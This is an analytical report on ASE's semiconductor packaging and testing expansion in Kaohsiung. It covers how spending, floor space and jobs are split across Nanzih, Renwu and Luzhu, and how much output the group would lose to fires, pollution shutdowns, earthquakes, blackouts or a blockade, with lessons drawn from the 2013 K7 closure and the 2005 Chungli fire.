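As part of the WUS project, ASE plans to build a 161-kilovolt substation inside the Nanzih park to keep the power supply to its production lines stable. Many Taiwanese factories take power at 22.8 kilovolts. At about seven times that voltage, delivering the same power takes a seventh of the current. Because heat loss depends on the square of the current, the same cable would lose about a fiftieth as much power as heat. Transformers at the substation then lower the voltage for use in the factory. ASE has not announced the substation's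 capacity, but a connection at this voltage normally serves a large industrial load.

The second phase at Luzhu will also have vibration control, with separate buildings for special gases, hazardous materials and wastewater treatment. ASE is separating these systems to stop them from interfering with each other and to contain accidents. A gas leak, for example, should not force the company to evacuate the wastewater plant, and a fire among stored solvents should not reach the gas supply. This layout needs more land than stacking everything in one building, and land is easier to find in Luzhu than in the older parts of Nanzih.

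### How much of it is in Nanzih?

The announced costs in Nanzih come to NT$40.7 billion: NT$5.26 billion for K18, NT$17.6 billion for K18B and NT$17.8 billion for Park III. Renwu and Luzhu, which are outside Nanzih, come to about NT$208 billion. On these figures, Nanzih has about 16% of the spending.

This share is too low because it leaves out the joint building with WUS. K13 was to cost about NT$240,000 per square metre, including equipment, if its area was the one now given for K18. Luzhu will cost about NT$460,000 per square metre. At those rates, the WUS building would cost between NT$27 billion and NT$52 billion, raising Nanzih's share to between 25% and 31%. Including K28 would lower the share a little. The totals are also not strictly comparable, since the K18 price covers only a building, and ASE doesn't specify how much of the cost of K18B or Park III is for machines.

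Nanzih's share is larger by other measures. K18 and the WUS building will together have about 222,000 square metres of floor space, slightly more than both phases of Luzhu. With K18B and Park III included, Nanzih could have close to half of the new space, depending on how many storeys ASE builds at Renwu. Park III and the WUS building are forecast to create nearly 3,500 jobs, or about 5,500 with K18B if it employs 2,000. Renwu and Luzhu are expected to create about 6,000.

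Renwu accounts for most of the gap between the measures. ASE expects just over 1,000 jobs there and is investing about NT$100 million per job, compared with NT$20 million at Luzhu and NT$12 million in Park III. Test machines are expensive and need few operators. A company short of land and workers in one district can therefore move testing elsewhere, which shifts a lot of capital but relatively few workers.

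ASE seems to be short of large plots in Nanzih. K13 required redevelopment, and ASE is sharing another project with its neighbour WUS. Mike Hung, an ASE executive, said the shared project would "improve land use efficiency". For Park III, ASE forecast annual output of NT$4.63 billion per hectare, a measure a company might use when its landlord rations land. The district can still take more buildings, but both projects of NT$100 billion or more went elsewhere.

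The supply of workers is harder to assess, because a job forecast doesn't show how many people are available. ASE will have to fill thousands of jobs in a district where TSMC also runs one of its most advanced fabs. Some workers could move from older packaging lines as ASE automates them. Building in Luzhu, further north, lets ASE recruit from a partly different area.

Kaohsiung as a whole accounts for only part of the group's expansion. The announced costs above total about NT$249 billion (US$7.8 billion) over several years, while ASEH plans to spend US$11.5 billion in 2026 alone. The rest of the money goes to other sites, including SPIL's, and to new machines in existing plants. TrendForce reported in July that the group had 13 new plants and eight expansions under way.

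### Why ASE keeps building in one city

Tien Wu's main argument for clustering is speed. On the February 2026 results call, he said ASE was planning its expansion together with customers, suppliers and other partners in Taiwan, and was buying factories from some of them "even with clean rooms already installed". A clean room, which has filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and humidity, takes a long time to build and test, so buying a finished one can save many months.

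He also argued that customers in a fast-changing market take their first product to the leading manufacturer. Engineers then have to adjust the chip, package and cooling together, which is easier when the firms are close to each other. At Renwu, ASE wants the same advantage in testing. WinWay's sockets and Horng Terng's machines wear out or need changes for each new chip, and a supplier on the same estate can deliver them sooner.

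Wu expects ASE to have a good chance of packaging Taiwan-made wafers in Taiwan. Nanzih and Luzhu both suit that plan because Nanzih is close to TSMC's Kaohsiung fab and Luzhu lies between Kaohsiung and TSMC's fabs in Tainan.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Taiwanese plants were fuller than the group's overseas plants in late 2025, as Wu's account would predict, but they would also have been fuller if customers had no alternative, since TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan. Much of the benefit also comes from being in southern Taiwan rather than in Nanzih. ASE expects Nanzih and Luzhu to support each other, so it evidently thinks the cluster can extend across the city.

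### What if AI demand weakens?

An OSAT's costs fall more slowly than its orders because some of them, such as the depreciation of machines, are fixed. In the second quarter of 2026, ASEH's gross margin on packaging and testing was 27.3%. If half of its production costs were fixed and half varied with the amount of work, a 20% fall in orders at unchanged prices would cut gross profit by 47%. Price cuts, which are common when plants compete for scarce work, would make the drop larger.

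ASEH is also borrowing to expand. Its interest-bearing debt grew by NT$40.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, to NT$306.2 billion, and it would still owe the interest if the new lines stood idle.

The Nanzih projects are more exposed to a change in demand than their modest cost suggests, because ASE is committing to them before it knows what customers will need when they are finished. In July 2026 ASEH said it already knew what customers would need in 2027, but K18B and Park III are due in 2028 and the WUS building in September 2029. The company expects computing to keep growing as a share of its revenue through 2028, but this is a forecast, not a set of orders.

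ASE can limit its losses by putting up a building and equipping it only as orders arrive. Construction was less than a third of the K13 budget, so most of the money would have stayed unspent if the building had stood empty. ASE can wait longer for orders before buying equipment in Nanzih than at Renwu, where testing is due to start in April 2027.

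## What would be lost if the site stopped?

The loss would depend on how much stopped at once and for how long. ASE lost production lines at K7, one of its Nanzih plants, for almost a year from December 2013. In 2005 a fire closed a building at Chungli, ASE's other large Taiwanese site. Group sales held up both times. A disaster that closed the whole Nanzih complex would be much harder to absorb, and a war or blockade would also cut off most of the plants that might take over its work.

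### One building: the K7 shutdown

On 1 October 2013 K7 discharged highly acidic wastewater containing nickel into the Houjin River. On 20 December Kaohsiung's Environmental Protection Bureau ordered the plant to shut. The Taipei Times reported that the bureau had found 4.38 milligrams of nickel per litre in the wastewater, more than 1,400 times the level in the river over the preceding months. The bureau also accused ASE of diluting the wastewater with tap water before inspectors took samples.

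When ASE closed the lines responsible for the nickel, 40% of K7's 5,000 workers were affected. The city did not allow the company to lay them off or put them on unpaid leave. ASE estimated the loss at up to US$18 million a month, according to the Taipei Times, and the whole plant brought in about 9% of the company's sales. *No jail for ASE employees polluting stream* (Pan) gives consistent figures. K7 had more than 30% of ASE Kaohsiung's sales, and ASE Kaohsiung had 28% of the group's, so K7's share was at least 8.4%. SPIL, then a competitor, has since joined the group, so the same plant would be a smaller part of it today.

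Analysts told the Taipei Times that ASE could cope for a while by moving equipment to its other Nanzih plants or sending work to Chungli. Chip companies had one or two months of stock, and winter was a slow season. Some of them still asked ASE's rivals whether they could take orders. According to a headline listed with DIGITIMES's *ASE accused of discharging wastewater into rivers*, a stoppage of more than three months could endanger chip supplies.

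The nickel lines reopened on 15 December 2014, after 360 days, according to ASE (2014). At US$18 million a month, the loss would have been a little over US$200 million. The actual loss was probably lower, since US$18 million was ASE's upper estimate and the company had time to move work. Chang (2014), in *A Letter to ASE Employees from Chairman*, reported record group revenue for that year, but that figure can't show whether particular customers had to wait for their chips.

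The courts later undid most of the penalties. In October 2014 a district court gave four employees suspended sentences of 16 to 22 months and fined ASE NT$3 million. The High Court acquitted five defendants in 2015 because the city had supplied too few pollution records to prove their guilt, the Taipei Times reported. In March 2016 another court revoked a separate fine of NT$102 million. The city had based that fine on 70 inspections, only six of which had found violations, according to the Taipei Times. A final ruling in June 2017 required the city to return the money. The dispute ended in 2024, when ASE agreed to pay a fine of NT$0.3 million and give NT$50 million (about US$1.5 million) for research on preventing water pollution, according to ASE Technology Holding. The stoppage therefore probably cost ASE far more than the penalties.

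A similar order could affect several plants at once. *Taiwan's Serial Water Polluter*, by the campaign group Citizen of the Earth, Taiwan, counts 29 environmental violations at ASE's Kaohsiung operation between March 2011 and December 2013. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found that the city had never approved K7's discharge through the zone's sewer to the sea, although the zone administration called the discharge legal. Other factories using that sewer could have faced the same dispute.

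ASE responded partly by reusing more water. In December 2013 it said it had put more than NT$750 million into a recycling system at a new building, K14 (Water Online, 2013). K14 is probably the recycling plant that opened in 2015. The recycling plant reduces the waste ASE discharges and the fresh water it needs, but if it failed, several factories could have trouble at once.

### A fire at Chungli

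The Chungli fire is a better test of how quickly ASE can move work, because it struck without warning. It broke out on 1 May 2005 in an eleven-storey building and burned the lower four floors, where ASE made materials for chip packages. Smoke damaged most of the equipment on the floors above, which was mainly for packaging and testing. ASE (2005) put the damage to equipment and stock on the burnt floors at US$130 million. By September, the estimate for the whole fire was US$148 million (Semiconductor Digest, 2005). Several of the Nanzih plants are also tall, so a fire on one floor there could stop a whole building.

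Chungli had about a tenth of ASE's capacity. ASE said Kaohsiung could take all the work it expected to divert, and named its plants in Malaysia, South Korea and Japan as further options. Within days, Jason Chang said most customers had agreed to use Kaohsiung. He expected the shutdown to cost about NT$1 billion in revenue, or 2% of the year's total, the Taipei Times reported. Intel, ATI and Nvidia seemed to suffer more inconvenience than harm, according to The Register's *ASE factory blaze impact 'limited'* (2005).

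Sales in the quarter of the fire were 1.3% higher than in the previous quarter, according to ASE. Compared with the same quarters of 2004, sales were 8% higher in the first quarter but 7% lower in the second. Weak demand may explain some of that change. Profits suffered more than sales, and ASE reported a net loss of NT$9.09 billion that August, according to the Taipei Times (2005). The loss was about twice the damage estimate, so the fire may not account for all of it. By September, packaging was running at full capacity again, and testing had nearly recovered.

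Customers had to approve the Kaohsiung plants before ASE could move their products there. In this process, called qualification, the new plant typically builds samples and the customer checks that they are reliable. It is unclear how long the approvals took in 2005, but ASE's revenue rose 10% between May and June, which suggests that many took weeks rather than months, or that customers had already approved Kaohsiung for similar products.

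An AI processor would probably take longer. MediaTek's large test package, for example, had to survive 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks, at 150 °C. Before that test, the plant must adjust its machines and build the samples. If the samples crack or warp, the engineers have to change the design and start again.

### The whole park: earthquakes, power and water

Earthquakes have done little lasting harm to ASE's plants so far. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in southern Taiwan on 6 February 2016, ASE (2016) reported no major damage and no effect on its operations in Kaohsiung or Chungli. It also reported no effect from another earthquake twelve days later. In April 2024 the strongest earthquake in 25 years led TSMC and UMC, another foundry, to halt some machines, according to Fortune (2024). ASEH said in its annual report for 2025 that earthquakes had interrupted production, mainly by cutting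 off the power, but had not damaged its machinery or the structure of its buildings.

This record does not show what would happen if a strong earthquake struck close to Nanzih. DIGITIMES reported that in January 2025, sensors recorded a ground acceleration of 84.9 gal (centimetres per second squared) at the science park in Tainan and 31.2 gal at the one in Kaohsiung. The Kaohsiung reading came from outside Nanzih, but it shows that some of southern Taiwan's recent earthquakes shook the Kaohsiung area much less than places nearer the source.

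Blackouts have been a more frequent problem. On 15 August 2017, a power failure across Taiwan hit two of ASE's Kaohsiung plants. Shen's *ASE output hit by power outage* gives an estimated loss of US$500,000 to US$800,000, and Focus Taiwan's *ASE losses from power outage estimated at US$800,000* (2017) gives the upper figure. ASE expected to lose roughly the same amount each day from the K7 closure. The estimate may leave out ruined dies, which generally belong to the customers.

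The blackout of 3 March 2022 was much larger. At the Hsinta power station, workers closed a switch onto a circuit breaker without checking whether it contained insulating gas. The resulting fault spread because engineers had set some of the protective equipment incorrectly. The Control Yuan found that the whole southern grid lost power and that 5.49 million households across Taiwan were affected. About 1.86 million customers lost power in Kaohsiung, according to the Kaohsiung City Government's *0303停電大事紀*, a log of the day. PTS's *Plants Need 2 to 3 Days to Restart Production* describes the effect on industry in general, but the damage to ASE is unknown.

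A three-day stop at all of ASE's Kaohsiung plants would be costly but manageable. If revenue was proportional to floor space, the plants brought in about US$12 million a day in 2025, so a three-day stop would delay or lose about US$35 million in sales. Only plants with spare capacity could make up some of the work later. The substation ASE plans in Nanzih would not help if the southern grid failed again, because it would have no power to deliver.

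A drought would give ASE more warning. ASEH says droughts have not directly affected it, although packaging and substrate production need a lot of water. It recycles wastewater, collects rain and plans to truck in water if necessary. Those measures could keep some lines running, but a severe drought might also slow the foundries that supply the wafers.

### How much output would the group lose?

Kaohsiung has about 35% of the group's floor space for packaging, testing and materials. If capacity is proportional to floor space, losing the site would leave the group with 65% of its capacity. If every plant had been running at 80% of capacity, the group's output would at first fall by 35%, from 80% of its original capacity to 52%. The other plants could then use their idle machines to raise output to 65%, leaving a lasting fall of about 19% from the original output.

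If a share *c* of capacity survives and the group was using a share *u* beforehand, output falls by a fraction 1 − *c*/*u*. It doesn't fall if *c* is larger than *u*.

| What stops | Capacity left | Lasting fall at 80% use | Lasting fall at 90% use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One building the size of K12 | 98% | None | None |
| Nanzih, at the low estimate of its size | 75% | 6% | 17% |
| All Kaohsiung | 65% | 19% | 28% |
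| All Taiwan | 22% | 72% | 75% |

The 80% column is close to the group's actual capacity use in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). At 85%, the top of the range for mid-2026, losing Kaohsiung would cut the group's output by about 24%.

The table is based on the assumption that any plant can do any other plant's work, but this is far from true. A wire-bonding line in Malaysia can't join dies to a fan-out layer, even if it has idle machines. If the group's advanced lines elsewhere were all full, it would lose all of Kaohsiung's advanced packaging output. For FOCoS, the loss could be close to 100% if ASE made all of it in Kaohsiung. SPIL has its own fan-out processes, but a customer would have to adapt its package to them and test it again.

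ASEH warns of long delivery times for new machines, which it buys from a small number of suppliers without binding supply agreements. Substrates might be less of a problem, because the surviving factories already relied mainly on outside suppliers. The group's own substrate plants, in Kaohsiung and Shanghai, supplied only 8.7% of its needs by value in 2025.

A stoppage could affect AI accelerators less than one would expect from Kaohsiung's floor space, because TSMC and SPIL handle much of the CoWoS work. If Nanzih does little of it, most accelerators could still be packaged. The effect would be larger if ASE does much of the "on substrate" half or the testing in Kaohsiung, because a chip cannot ship until every step is done. The lines planned for K18B and the joint building with WUS would make accelerators more dependent on the site.

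### Which plants could take over?

After a fire in one building, ASE could turn first to its other Nanzih plants, as the analysts suggested in 2013. If the whole park stopped, the newer sites at Luzhu, Dashe and Renwu could help only if they had power and were undamaged. Chungli is far enough north to escape many southern disasters, but it has only a third of Kaohsiung's floor space, so it could not take in Kaohsiung's work the way Kaohsiung could take in Chungli's in 2005.

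SPIL is the most useful substitute within Taiwan because it has nearly as much space there as the Kaohsiung operation, mostly in the centre of the island. It opened a plant at Huwei, Yunlin County, in September 2025 and broke ground on another at Douliu, in the same county, on 11 August 2026. The Douliu plant will cost about NT$100 billion and will package and test AI chips using CoWoS, according to Focus Taiwan's *SPIL breaks ground on advanced IC packaging, testing plant in Yunlin* (2026).

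The Yunlin plants also show how long replacement capacity takes to build. Huwei opened 34 months after SPIL broke ground there, and the first phase at Douliu is due in 2028 (劉, 2026, *矽品精密斗六廠動土擴大雲林佈局 打造全球 AI 先進封測關鍵引擎*). SPIL is also expanding in Tainan, but that site would be less useful as a backup because it is also in southern Taiwan.

In 2013 analysts named SPIL among the rivals that might keep any orders ASE lost. Both companies now belong to ASEH, which would keep the revenue from work that moved to SPIL. Customers could also go to Amkor or JCET. ASEH says that most of its customers already use more than one supplier, which would save time on contracts, but the second supplier may not be approved to make the same product.

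ASE's largest packaging and testing plants abroad are in Penang (1.7 million square feet) and Paju, South Korea (1.5 million). Penang mainly serves chip companies that have their own factories, while Paju specialises in radio, sensor and automotive chips. Both could take over some ordinary work, but neither is an obvious replacement for an AI packaging line. *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push* (Wang, 2026) reports that ASE and SPIL are among the Taiwanese packagers expanding outside Taiwan and China in response to geopolitical risk.

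Other companies are adding advanced packaging capacity in the United States. TSMC said in March 2025 that it would build two packaging plants in Arizona. Amkor broke ground on its own Arizona site in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. Such plants can't replace capacity lost in Kaohsiung until they open and customers approve them.

### If all of Taiwan were cut off

A blockade could stop the Nanzih complex without damaging it. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and the packagers also need to import materials and ship finished chips abroad. ASEH could lose the use of its Kaohsiung and Chungli plants and SPIL's Taiwanese plants at the same time. Together they hold 78% of its packaging, testing and materials space. About half of the remaining space is in China, and many customers might be unable to use it during a war. Without the Chinese plants, the group would have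 11% of its space left.

ASEH's revenue is also concentrated in Taiwan, though somewhat less so. Its Taiwanese operations brought in 58.9% of revenue in 2025, up from 55.1% in 2024. These figures include electronics assembly. Fortune reported that Taiwanese firms make and assemble "the vast majority" of the semiconductors in devices. That includes work done at the firms' plants abroad, and it covers ordinary chips as well as AI processors.

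The worst problem in a blockade would be the loss of wafers, because TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan. Packaging plants abroad would therefore protect the supply of AI chips only to the extent that they could get wafers made outside Taiwan. They could package dies from TSMC's Arizona fabs, for example, which would otherwise have to go to Taiwan. If an earthquake closed Nanzih but spared TSMC's fabs, wafers would keep coming, and packaging could become the bottleneck.

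### Does clustering make the risk worse?

ASE builds its plants close together mainly to save time and money, but the short distances also help when only one building fails. Engineers can move machines to a nearby plant, and staff from the closed plant can work next door. A company with the same plants scattered across ten countries might take longer to recover from a fire.

The same closeness makes a larger disaster worse, because neighbouring plants share a power grid, a water supply and earthquake risk. Luzhu, Dashe and Renwu would probably escape a fire in Nanzih, but they depend on the same southern grid. SPIL's sites in central Taiwan offer better protection against a local earthquake, but only plants abroad would help much in a blockade. ASEH warns that fragmented operations could make it more vulnerable to market disruptions, but it gives no figures to compare that risk with the risk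 of concentration.

ASE could keep the cluster and still reduce the risk by having customers approve a second plant, outside southern Taiwan, before anything goes wrong. Customers would pay for samples and tests they might never need, but could save weeks or months in an emergency. The second plant would also need idle machines. ASE had enough of these in Kaohsiung in 2005, but by mid-2026 the group had few outside its newest lines.
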